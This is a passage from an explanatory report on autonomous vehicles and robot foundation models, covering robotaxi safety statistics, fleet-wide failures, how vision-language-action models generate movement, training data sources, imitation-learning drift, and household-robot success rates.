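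Tesla's service is much smaller than Waymo's but growing quickly. Tesla announced its first million unsupervised miles in September 2026 (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). In early December it claimed ten million autonomous miles, though Kothari notes that this total may include supervised driving (*Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). For one week in October, Tesla's cars drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's did, while Waymo's drove seven times as many as Tesla's nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

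The largest Chinese figures come from Baidu's Apollo Go. Its cars drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter of 2026, and more than 390 million (about 240 million miles) in total by the end of October, according to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026). Baidu does not say how much of this was driverless. It also counts 30 cities, but 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) notes that these range from test sites to full driverless service.

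### What company leaders forecast

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012: ordinary people will have access within five years | Public service in 2020, in one metropolitan area |
| Mark Fields, Ford, 2016: ride-hailing cars without steering wheels in 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint developer, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| General Motors, 2017: robotaxis in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise first charged for driverless rides in 2022; GM stopped funding them in 2024 |
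| Waymo, 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day, by about 2022 | About 4,000 cars of all types in October 2026 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019: over a million robotaxis in 2020 | First public rides in 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat |

All five forecasts were too early. The leaders who made them were also raising money or selling cars, so their forecasts are poor evidence of what disinterested engineers believed. Brin's date for a first service was off by only about three years, but the forecasts of scale were much further off. According to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026), Waymo now plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, about five years later than it first hoped.

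Despite these misses, the service grew quickly after the long delay in getting it to work in its first few cities. Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

### What took so long

Much of the delay came from the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together common. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd event, such as a mattress on the road or a police officer waving cars through a red light, and a car meets each kind once in ten million miles. It will meet some odd event every 1,000 miles, but in 1.3 million miles of testing, engineers would see only about 12% of the kinds. If they fixed everything they had seen, the car would still be unprepared for most odd events. Waymo's present fleet would meet each kind about every 18 days. Because a larger fleet meets rare events sooner, progress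 can look slow for years and then speed up, though this is only one reason. However, the evaluation group METR has measured slower improvement in driver assistance than in AI's software work.

Companies also had to map the streets. Before it opens in a city, Waymo records a three-dimensional map of lanes, kerbs, signs and signals. Each car compares the map with what its laser scanners and cameras detect to work out its position to within centimetres and where to look for a traffic light. The map largely solves the localisation problem that troubled robots in DARPA's underground contest. However, the cars stay within the mapped area, and the company has to update the map when roadworks change the streets.

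Remote assistance handles some of the remaining problems. When a Waymo car encounters something it cannot interpret, it can ask a human agent for information, such as whether a lane is closed. The car still controls its own steering and brakes. Waymo says this arrangement has helped it expand safely and cites an outside audit that found the cars still count as autonomous. These cars come closest to the supervised robots described earlier. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. That ratio suggests that the average car needs little help, but Waymo does not publish how often its cars request help.

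Regulators partly determined how quickly driverless cars reached the public. When RAND published its report in 2016, California still required a trained driver behind the wheel. The state opened applications for driverless testing in 2018, but it did not let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours until August 2023. In China, city authorities decide which roads the cars may use, whether companies may charge and how many cars they may add, according to 虎嗅网. Accidents caused further delays. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking away. Uber halted its tests, and in 2020 it sold its self-driving business.

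### 275 million miles without a death

Companies also needed evidence that the cars were safe, which is hard to get because human drivers so rarely kill anyone. Kalra and Paddock started from the American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The exact formula behind the rule of three then gives the number of miles, *n*, that cars must drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate per mile is no higher than *F*:

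*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*).

To show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That minimum holds only if nobody dies. With one death, meeting the same standard takes about 435 million miles, and with two, about 578 million. Showing that cars with a death rate 20% below the human rate are better is harder. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an 80% chance of detecting that difference would require 11 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars more than 500 years. They concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test-driving before release, and they recommended pilot services, with rules that change as evidence comes in. The services in Phoenix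 and San Francisco roughly followed that approach.

Waymo must have passed 275 million miles in July 2026, but it has not completed RAND's test. At least one fatal crash has involved a Waymo car. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Waymo counts deaths among its serious crashes and does not report them separately, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 275 million miles, so even zero deaths would barely have been significant.

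The comparison has other problems. The formula assumes one unchanging car, but Waymo has updated its software and hardware many times. The national death rate also includes deaths on motorways, on country roads and on motorcycles, while most of Waymo's miles are on city streets.

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes much less driving than comparing death rates. The basic test would need only 3.9 million injury-free miles, given the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The best safety evidence so far is therefore about injuries.

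### Safety compared with human drivers

Waymo counts all the crashes it must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, regardless of fault. It compares them with police-reported crashes by human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Over 271.3 million miles in five areas, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (about 3 against an expected 58), 82% fewer with any reported injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag opened.

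| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Side contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

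The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, probably because a car can do little about the driver behind it. IIHS found that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive.

Waymo has a stake in these results, but it publishes the underlying data, and the method comes from peer-reviewed work such as Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, which covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo assumes that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, and it raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

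The reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injury crashes. Airbags open even in empty cars, which suggests that the lower injury rate isn't just due to cars driving without passengers. The comparison could also be biased because human drivers include drunk people and people in old cars. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo compared claims over 25 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with claims for human-driven cars built between 2018 and 2021, and still found 90% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo.

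The independent IIHS study is less favourable to Waymo but still clearly positive. It used crash reports for 2021 to 2024, removing duplicates and keeping only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as in Waymo's own analysis. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on few miles.

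These results apply only to Waymo and the conditions it has driven in. Its benchmarks exclude motorways, and none of the five areas gets as much snow as Denver, where it opened to the public in September 2026. Other American companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for them. 凤凰网's *李彦宏：自动驾驶安全性约为人类司机10倍* (2026) reports that Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said in November 2026 that robotaxis had a safety record about ten times better than that of human drivers, but he did not support this with a comparison as detailed as Waymo's.

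### Failures that came with scale

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about six metres. The recovery formula given earlier does not account for harm caused by the recovery attempt itself, as happened here.

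Cruise left the dragging out of its first accounts to officials. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company recalled the software on all 950 of its cars. In 2024 it admitted filing a false report with NHTSA and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors gave up on the service that December, 14 months after the crash.

In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin recorded about 20 cases of Waymo cars passing school buses that had their stop signs out and red lights flashing, when American drivers must stop. Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall of more than 3,000 cars in December, but the district reported further violations after the update. The problem involved no crashes, but federal accident investigators opened an inquiry in January 2026.

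On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic signals across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes sends a human agent a request for confirmation, a precaution from the early days of the service. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals correctly that day, but the requests arrived faster than agents could answer them, and cars waited in junctions until the company suspended the service.

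The most serious stoppage of 2026 was in Wuhan, where Apollo Go had run driverless cars commercially since August 2022. At the end of March, many of its cars stopped abnormally, and the company suspended paid rides citywide. Some districts reopened after months of corrective work. 虎嗅网 reports that in November the company was still testing in one of them before a phased return. It also reports that regulators ordered checks across the industry and that several other operators slowed their expansion.

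Crash statistics leave out most of these incidents, because a car that passes a school bus or blocks a junction has hit nothing. In March 2026, a Waymo car held up an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev, an unofficial copy of reporting by The Verge. That delay doesn't count as a crash either. A fleet can injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still cause minor or serious problems for emergency crews.

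### When every car has the same fault

All the cars in a robotaxi fleet run much the same software and depend on the same maps, network and agents, so one condition can stop hundreds of them at once. Human drivers make mistakes separately. If one misjudges a traffic light that has lost power, a driver three streets away is no more likely to do the same.

Suppose a fleet has 4,000 cars, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of getting stuck in any given hour. If the failures are independent, about four cars get stuck in a typical hour, and more than a dozen do so in only two or three hours a year. A small rescue crew can cope with that. Now suppose a shared fault causes all the failures, so that all 4,000 cars stop at once about every six weeks and none get stuck in between. The second fleet can block traffic across a city, even though both fleets have the same average number of stuck cars and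 the same mean time between failures of 1,000 hours per car.

Faults that affect many cars at once also overwhelm the remote agents who are supposed to help. If 70 agents each need one minute per request, they can answer 70 requests a minute. That is enough for 3,000 cars that each request help once an hour at random times, which comes to 50 requests a minute on average. But if a power cut makes 500 cars request help in the same minute, the last one waits about seven minutes, even if the agents handle nothing else.

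Miles driven are a poor measure of the risk from faults shared across a fleet. The 7,000 dark signals that Waymo's cars encountered repeatedly tested how a car crosses a junction, but they all came from one blackout, so they tested only once how the fleet copes with a blackout. A company learns about shared faults from separate blackouts, floods and network failures, and it may have been through only a few of each.

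A large advantage of shared software is that a company can send a correction to every car overnight after a crash, whereas at most one human driver learns from it. The first correction may not work, as happened with the school buses in Austin.

### What carries over to other robots

Driverless cars had several advantages that household robots lack. Lanes, signals and traffic law make other people's behaviour on the road fairly predictable. One map serves every car in a city, whereas a map of a kitchen serves one robot and goes out of date when the furniture is moved. A car only has to control its speed and direction and avoid touching anything, while a household robot has to handle objects. Car makers could also use police records to set a human standard to beat, but nobody keeps comparable statistics on how often people break things or trip while doing housework.

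In other respects, household robots are easier to deploy than driverless cars. Most of their failures waste a few minutes or break a cup, so a company can sell a robot that still fails several times a day. No city would accept that failure rate from a car. A wheeled robot can also stop in the middle of a living room without causing a crash when it can't determine what to do. But stopping doesn't always work, because a humanoid on a staircase has to keep balancing, and a robot that freezes while holding a pan of boiling water still has to put it down safely.

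Remote help should also work for home robots, but each helper may cover fewer machines and would see inside people's homes. If a robot needs help for one minute in every ten, one person can look after at most ten robots, compared with Waymo's 43 cars per agent. Home robots will certainly share faults too, since a faulty update sent to 100,000 homes would affect all of their robots by the next morning.

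How much safety evidence a robot needs depends on its job. RAND's 275 million miles would take 11 million hours to drive at 25 miles per hour. Showing that a home robot seriously injures someone less than once in a million hours would take about three million hours without such an injury, or just over a year for 1,000 robots working eight hours a day. A robot that folds towels may need less evidence than that, and one that lifts a frail person out of the bath may need more.

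## How do robot foundation models turn images and instructions into movement?

The robots that now fold towels and tidy kitchens mostly run a large neural network that learned from recordings of people at work. Older field robots ran a chain of separate programs. A perception program turned camera and laser data into a list of objects and positions, a planning program worked out a path, and a control program drove the motors to follow it. Most robots in DARPA's contests worked roughly like this, with people handling what the programs couldn't.

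Each program in such a chain relies on the previous one's output being correct. Suppose a camera points one degree away from the angle its software assumes, and a cup stands 80 cm in front of it. The perception program then places the cup 1.4 cm from its true position. The planner computes a valid path to the wrong point, the controller follows it to within a millimetre, and the gripper knocks the cup over. The planner cannot correct the mistake because it never receives the image. Later programs can also fail to pass information back to earlier ones, as happened when one of CERBERUS's walking robots lost time at two traffic cones.

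Mistakes are easier to trace in the chain of programs than in a single network, which has no log entry for the cup's estimated position. With the chain, an engineer can look up that estimate and find out which program was wrong.

### One control cycle

A vision-language-action model (VLA) replaces most of this chain with one network that goes from camera images and a written instruction to movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe a recent VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. It has about five billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. One cycle runs as follows:

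1. The robot collects images from up to four cameras, the positions of its joints and an instruction such as "peel vegetables". It can also supply up to six frames of recent history per camera, one second apart.
2. A vision-language network with four billion parameters encodes all of this as lists of numbers. This network had already trained on images and text, so it can connect the word "peeler" with the object in the picture.
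3. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the action expert, uses the encoding to produce a *chunk* of 50 movement targets. Most of the company's robots follow 50 targets a second, so a chunk covers one second.
4. A simple controller drives the motors towards the first 15 or 25 targets, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds.
5. The robot switches to a newer chunk, and the cycle repeats.

The networks need time to compute, so they work on the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one. Ai and colleagues simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds in training so that the model would learn to join the chunks smoothly.

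New images don't affect a chunk of actions that is already under way. If someone nudges a mug and it slides at 10 cm per second, it moves 5 cm in half a second, and the gripper may close where the mug used to be. If the mug is still standing, the next cycle can correct the error.

### Movements written as tokens

The first VLAs produced movements in the same form as language models produce text, as tokens. These are units from a fixed vocabulary, usually words or parts of words. *RT-2* (2023) describes a model that divides the range of each dimension of movement into 256 equal bins and gives each bin a token. A movement then becomes a string of numbers, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", an example from *Open X-Embodiment* (2023). During robot tasks, the software blocks every token that does not stand for a movement, so the model cannot reply with a sentence. This method is attractive because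 an existing vision-language model can learn to control a robot without any new parts being added to the model.

The drawbacks are rounding and speed. If one dimension covers 20 cm, each bin is about 0.8 mm wide, and rounding can shift the target by up to 0.4 mm. That would use up most of the half-millimetre of play in the earlier plug-and-socket example. Generation is slow because a language model normally produces tokens one at a time. A chunk of 50 movements with seven numbers each takes 350 tokens, and the robot has to wait for all of them.

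*FAST* (2025) shortens the string by compressing it. The method describes each joint's path through the chunk as a sum of slow and fast oscillations, much as a JPEG file describes an image. Smooth movements consist mostly of slow oscillations, so many of the numbers describing the fast ones round to zero. A second step replaces common sequences of numbers with single tokens. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* reports an average of 42 FAST tokens per chunk in tests at the Toyota Research Institute. *ActionPiece* (2026) lists several newer methods that learn the whole encoding from data.

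### Flow matching

Many recent models, including π0.7, generate movements by flow matching, a method related to the one behind many image generators. The network starts from random numbers and shifts them, in a few steps, into a plausible movement. It produces the whole chunk at once, without rounding to bins.

For training, let *a* be a recorded movement, *ε* random noise, *o* what the robot observed at the time, and *τ* a number between 0 and 1. The software mixes the movement with the noise:

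*x*(*τ*) = *τa* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*.

At *τ* = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at *τ* = 1 it is the recorded movement. As *τ* rises, the mixture travels in a straight line from one to the other, with velocity *a* − *ε*. The network *v* receives the mixture, the observation and *τ*, and has to predict that velocity. Training adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to minimise the loss

*L*(*θ*) = the average of ‖*v*(*x*(*τ*), *o*, *τ*) − (*a* − *ε*)‖².

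At run time there is no recorded movement to copy. The software draws fresh noise as *x*(0) and moves it along the predicted velocity in steps of size *δ* until *τ* reaches 1:

*x*(*τ* + *δ*) = *x*(*τ*) + *δ* · *v*(*x*(*τ*), *o*, *τ*).

Lin and colleagues write the loss with this sign. *π0* (2024), which describes an earlier Physical Intelligence model, gives the target as *ε* − *a*. Under the paper's own run-time rule, that target would push the noise away from the movement.

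In a one-dimensional example, a demonstrator moved the gripper 4 cm to the right, so *a* = 4, and the noise happens to be −1. The correct velocity is 4 − (−1) = 5. At *τ* = 0.25, the mixture is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × (−1) = 0.25. If the network predicts a velocity of 4.6, its squared error is 0.16, and training moves the prediction towards 5. Once the network predicts correctly, ten steps of size 0.1 each add 0.5, taking the value from −1 to 4. If the noise is 2 instead, the correct velocity is 2, and ten steps that each add 0.2 also end at 4. The π0 model does this for 900 numbers at once (50 time steps with 18 dimensions each), also in ten steps, while π0.7 takes five.

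Starting from noise helps when there is more than one good movement. Suppose a bottle stands in the way, and half the demonstrators moved 4 cm to the left and half to the right. A network trained to output a single best guess under squared error would output the average, which is zero, and the robot would hit the bottle. With flow matching, an ideally trained network turns any noise above zero into +4 cm and any noise below zero into −4 cm, so the robot goes around one side or the other.

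π0.7 uses tokens as well. Its vision-language network trains on FAST tokens, which Ai and colleagues consider more stable, while the action expert trains by flow matching and cannot alter the larger network. Whether the tokens are worth having is less clear. Lin and colleagues compared 89 policies in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real trials, and found no significant gain from adding action tokens to the training data. They used a different design, though, so the result may not apply to π0.7.

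### Where the training data comes from

Teleoperation produces the recordings that best match the job, because they come from the robot that will do it. It is also expensive. Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot* that it ties up a robot and a person, that the operator often cannot feel what the robot touches, and that apparently only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

Handheld grippers let people collect training data without a robot. A person does a task while holding a gripper like the robot's, and cameras and software record where it goes. Xiaomi collected recordings this way in more than 1,700 kinds of setting, including homes, shops, factories and outdoor spaces, according to Xiaomi Robotics' *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). According to the technical paper of the same name, software cut the recordings into short clips, and a vision-language model described what changed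 in each one. Labelling the whole collection this way took about two weeks. From these clips, the robot model learned which movements turn one scene into another. A second training phase used over 10,000 hours of data, including some from real robots, to teach the model to follow ordinary commands and move real arms.

Generalist, a company that trains models for many kinds of robot, released GEN-1 in April 2026. In the first phase of training, the model learned from recordings made by low-cost devices that people wore during everyday activities, with no robot data. It then needed about one hour of robot data to learn each new task and adapt to the robot's body for the first time. The best evidence that the first phase matters comes from the previous model, GEN-0, which averaged 64% success on tasks the company chose, compared with 19% without that phase.

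Ordinary video of people is easier to collect, but it contains no robot commands, so researchers have to infer the movements from the picture. NVIDIA found that a model's error in predicting human movements fell steadily as first-person video increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. Images with text are also useful, even though they contain no movement. Lin and colleagues found that training only on robot data eroded what the vision-language network had already learned. Adding images with text improved results on unfamiliar tasks and instructions, but made no significant difference on familiar tasks.

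Some teams also use simulation to train their models. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a humanoid model trained on a mixture of video, synthetic data and real robot recordings. Simulation has long worked better for walking than for tasks that involve contact with objects, but *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that researchers now use it to teach robots to align gears and connect cables. Docca writes for NVIDIA, which makes simulation software for this purpose, so the article is better evidence of what researchers are attempting than of how reliable the resulting robots are.

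| Kind of data | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Robot demonstrations | π0, 2024 | About 10,000 hours |
| Real robots in homes | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, July 2026 | Over 7,200 hours |
| Handheld grippers | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, July 2026 | Over 100,000 hours |
| Wearable devices | GEN-1, April 2026 | Over 500,000 hours |
| First-person human video | NVIDIA's largest test | 20,000 hours |
| Images with text | Toyota Research Institute study | 50 million samples |

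Generalist's half a million hours of data is about 50 times what π0 had 18 months earlier. The increase was possible because Generalist stopped relying on robots to collect the data. The extra hours show how people move objects, but not how a particular robot arm slips, lags or overheats.

### What π0.7 adds

Earlier models learned mainly from good demonstrations, since a network that copies bad ones gets worse. Many recordings went unused because robots fail often. Ai and colleagues kept the failures and labelled each recording with its length. People also score its quality from 1 to 5 and mark the parts where the robot made a mistake. With these labels, the network can learn from clumsy attempts without treating them as good ones.

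At run time, the software always sets the labels to quality 5 and no mistakes, with a speed near the fast end of the recordings for that task. It can also strengthen the labels' effect by computing each flow-matching step with and without them, then moving the result further in the direction of the difference.

The team tested the idea by training one version without the labels and another without recordings of earlier models' test runs. Both did worse than the full model on all four tasks (two kinds of laundry, making espresso and building boxes), especially in successes per hour. This is good evidence that the labels and the recordings help, but it does not show how much the model learned from failures, because the recordings also included runs by earlier models that had become very good at these tasks through reinforcement learning.

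The second addition is pictures of *subgoals*, which show what the robot's cameras should see a few seconds later. A picture of the gripper on the fridge handle shows how to grip it, a detail missing from the instruction "open the fridge door." A separate network, built from a 14-billion-parameter image generator, draws these pictures from the current camera views and the next subtask. It draws new ones when the subtask changes or after four seconds. The action expert then has the simpler task of finding movements that lead from the current view to the pictured one. Because the image generator learned from web images and video, it can depict tasks that no robot in the training data has done.

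A third network chooses the subtasks, or a person can supply them. Ai and colleagues talked a robot through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one instruction at a time. They could then use such sessions to train the third network to give the instructions itself.

These additions make π0.7 a chain again. If the image generator puts the handle on the wrong side of the door, the action expert receives a wrong target, much as the old planner received a wrong position. The expert still receives the camera images, so it may be able to correct the error. The team also left out parts of the prompt at random during training, so the model can work without the generated images.

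### Why imitation drifts

A policy that copies demonstrations learns what to do in the situations its demonstrators encountered. If a gripper strays 5 mm from the usual path, the camera view differs slightly from every view in the demonstrations, so the next movement is a little worse and the gripper strays further. Skilled demonstrators make this problem harder to fix because they rarely make mistakes, and so rarely show how to recover from them.

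Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound on the damage. Let *T* be the number of steps in the task, and *ε* the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert in situations the expert would meet. (This *ε* has nothing to do with the noise in flow matching.) If each step costs between 0 and 1, the total cost *J* satisfies

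*J*(policy) ≤ *J*(expert) + *T*²*ε*.

The square has a simple explanation. The policy has *T* chances to make its first error, each with a probability of about *ε*. After that error it may be in unfamiliar territory and get up to *T* further steps wrong. Multiplying the three gives *T*²*ε*. The table shows the expected number of wrong steps for a policy with an error rate of 0.1%:

| Steps in the task | If it recovers at once | If it never recovers | Bound |
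|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

A real robot is somewhere between the two middle columns. Drift also makes the *p*ⁿ formula for long tasks unreliable, because one error makes the next more likely.

The standard remedy is to collect corrections. Ross and colleagues call their method DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
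2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain the policy and repeat.

The policy now learns from its own typical mistakes. The extra loss falls to at most *uTε*, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards, *T* is the number of steps in the task, and *ε* is now the error rate in situations the policy gets itself into. If an expert always needed five extra steps to recover from an error, a policy with a 0.1% error rate would lose about five steps in a 1,000-step task, compared with 368 if it never recovered.

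An expert's corrections cannot help a robot recover from a mistake that can't be undone, such as dropping a glass. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, no algorithm can keep error from growing with the square of the task's length, even if it can consult an expert during training.

When the policy controlling a real robot starts to go wrong, a person often takes over, and the takeover becomes training data. The recordings for π0.7 include such interventions. A company that pays people to take over therefore also collects the data most likely to make takeovers less frequent.

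Drift was also the usual justification for carrying out part of a chunk without new images. At 50 steps per second, a robot that replans at every step makes 3,000 decisions a minute, while one that replans every half second makes only 120 and so has fewer chances to drift. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested this explanation and found a more important one, which is that human demonstrators act partly from memory. If a person pauses before lifting a lid, a policy that receives only the last one or two frames cannot tell whether the pause has just begun or should be over. The robot may then stay paused, unless it is carrying out a chunk that continues past the pause.

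Zeng and colleagues trained policies on simulated experts, some with memory and some without. When the expert had no memory, replanning at every step generally worked best. On a furniture-assembly task, collecting corrections to reduce drift had a much smaller effect than changing the expert. Policies with a long enough history also did best when they replanned at every step. An earlier study found that executing a chunk of several actions before replanning helped even when the expert had no memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data was limited or the expert was unreliable. If they are right, robots with longer memories could stop moving for half a second at a time without using new observations. Docca mentions RoboTTT, which extends a policy's history about a thousandfold.

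### New objects, worn gears and flat batteries

VLAs address the unfamiliar objects and small changes that defeated many older robots. A VLA that receives images of an unexpectedly long drill bit, like the one that troubled KAIST's robot, can adjust to it if its training was varied enough. *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026) reports that Generalist's newer model, GEN-1.5, can handle larger changes. Researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then swapped the brush for a banana, and the robot swept with the banana. When they gave it a dustpan, it pushed the blocks on with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. GEN-1.5 can also attempt a task after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without retraining. Generalist compares this to reminding the model of something it can almost do, so one demonstration is unlikely to teach an entirely new skill.

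A VLA can also handle varied instructions more easily than a robot with a fixed list of commands. Lin and colleagues tested requests such as "writing tools" for pens and found that training on images with text helped their robots follow them.

Recovery improves when the training data contains mistakes and repairs. Physical Intelligence's announcement *π0* (2024) describes a laundry robot that recovered when people interfered with its work. Generalist reports that when a washer slips in GEN-1's grip, the robot may put it down and pick it up again, push it against a slot to turn it, or use its other hand. These methods raise *r*, the chance that a repair works, more clearly than *d*, the chance that the robot notices the failure. If a cube on a transparent lid looks as if it is in the box, a VLA gets no signal to try again. Generalist also warns that unplanned behaviour is sometimes a liability.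 A cleaning robot driving out of a shop is one example.

Better policies help much less with hardware problems. A VLA receives the joint positions, so it can detect that an arm has stopped short and may move it further, but it cannot replace a stripped gear or cool an overheated forearm. π0.7 also receives no direct measurement of touch, so it has to infer from images and joint positions whether a wet glass is slipping. Better data collection may help. *Towards Scaling Embodied Data for Robot Learning* (Tao, 2025) describes a low-cost teleoperation system that lets the operator feel forces, and a way of training policies to combine force with vision. The robot would still need force sensors that survive daily use.

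The inputs to π0.7 do not include the battery level, so another program has to send the robot to its charger. Running a network with billions of parameters also uses power. Ando (2026) argues in *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics* that a single VLA cannot deal with limits on delay, energy, heat and safety, and that engineers should divide the work between the robot, nearby computers and the cloud.

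Running the policy in the cloud saves power on the robot but brings back an old weakness, dependence on a network connection. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service in which customers train the company's models on their own data and run them on its servers. If such a model sends one-second chunks, as π0.7 does, a robot that loses its connection runs out of instructions within a second. It then needs an onboard program that can stop it safely.

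## How often do foundation-model robots succeed in places they have not seen?

The humanoid with the most detailed published results completed a little over half its chores in homes it had never entered. The best robots now succeed about 99% of the time at some practised tasks, but those results do not show how well they would work in a new place. A robot that reliably folds 200 boxes in a row might still fail to fold them in another building.

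Transfer tests also differ in whether the place, the objects, the task or the robot's body is new. Companies call all of these results zero-shot, meaning that the model had no training on whatever was new, so a zero-shot success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what that was.

### Practised tasks

Generalist's GEN-1 has some of the highest success rates, after training on about an hour of robot data for each task. Generalist compared it with the previous model, GEN-0, and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining, the broad first phase of training.

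| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 | GEN-1's run without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% | Over 200 |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% | 200 |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% | 100 |

GEN-1 also folded 86 T-shirts and packed 1,800 blocks without intervention. If those runs contained no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3.5% for the shirts and below 0.2% for the blocks.

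A run without intervention may still include failures, because a robot can drop a block, pick it up and carry on. Generalist also chose which runs to publish. A robot with a 99% success rate would get through 200 boxes without a failure about one time in seven, so a company that films for long enough will record such a run.

GEN-1 is also faster, folding a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for GEN-0. At that pace, a robot working nonstop with a 99% success rate would fail on about three boxes an hour. Generalist acknowledges that its robots succeed less than 99% of the time on some tasks it has tried, and that some jobs need a success rate above 99%.

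Other companies report similar reliability at folding. Sunday Robotics, which is developing a home robot, reported that its ACT-2 model folded a garment successfully in 778 of 785 autonomous attempts (99.1%). DYNA Robotics' towel-folding robots have a 99% pass rate. That is stronger evidence because it comes from months of paid work, although the towels are nearly all alike.

### Thirty rented homes

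Figure ran a much harder test of whether a robot can work in unfamiliar places. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in its Figure 03 humanoid running a new model, Helix 2.5, announced on 17 September 2026. The robot had three chores: putting 13 to 15 toys in a basket, folding four towels and putting them in a basket, and making a bed.

*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of Figure's results, gives the trial rules and counts. Before each trial, people scattered the toys over floors, sofas and tables, dropped the towels in any position or messed up the bedding. The robot got no credit for finishing part of a chore, and any safety intervention ended the trial as a failure. It had one minute per toy, three minutes per towel, and one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet.

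| Chore | Items in a trial | Without pretraining | Helix 2.5 | Implied success per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put away toys | 13 to 15 | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) | 94% |
| Fold towels | 4 | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) | 89% |
| Make the bed | 4 | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) | 91% |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) | |

The last column gives an estimated success rate per item, found by applying the earlier *p*ⁿ formula in reverse. This treats a bed as four items (two pillows and two sides of a duvet) and assumes that every item is equally hard and independent of the others. The robot completed the toy chore least often, but it probably handled each toy more reliably than each towel or piece of bedding. It failed the toy chore more often because it had to handle about 14 items instead of four.

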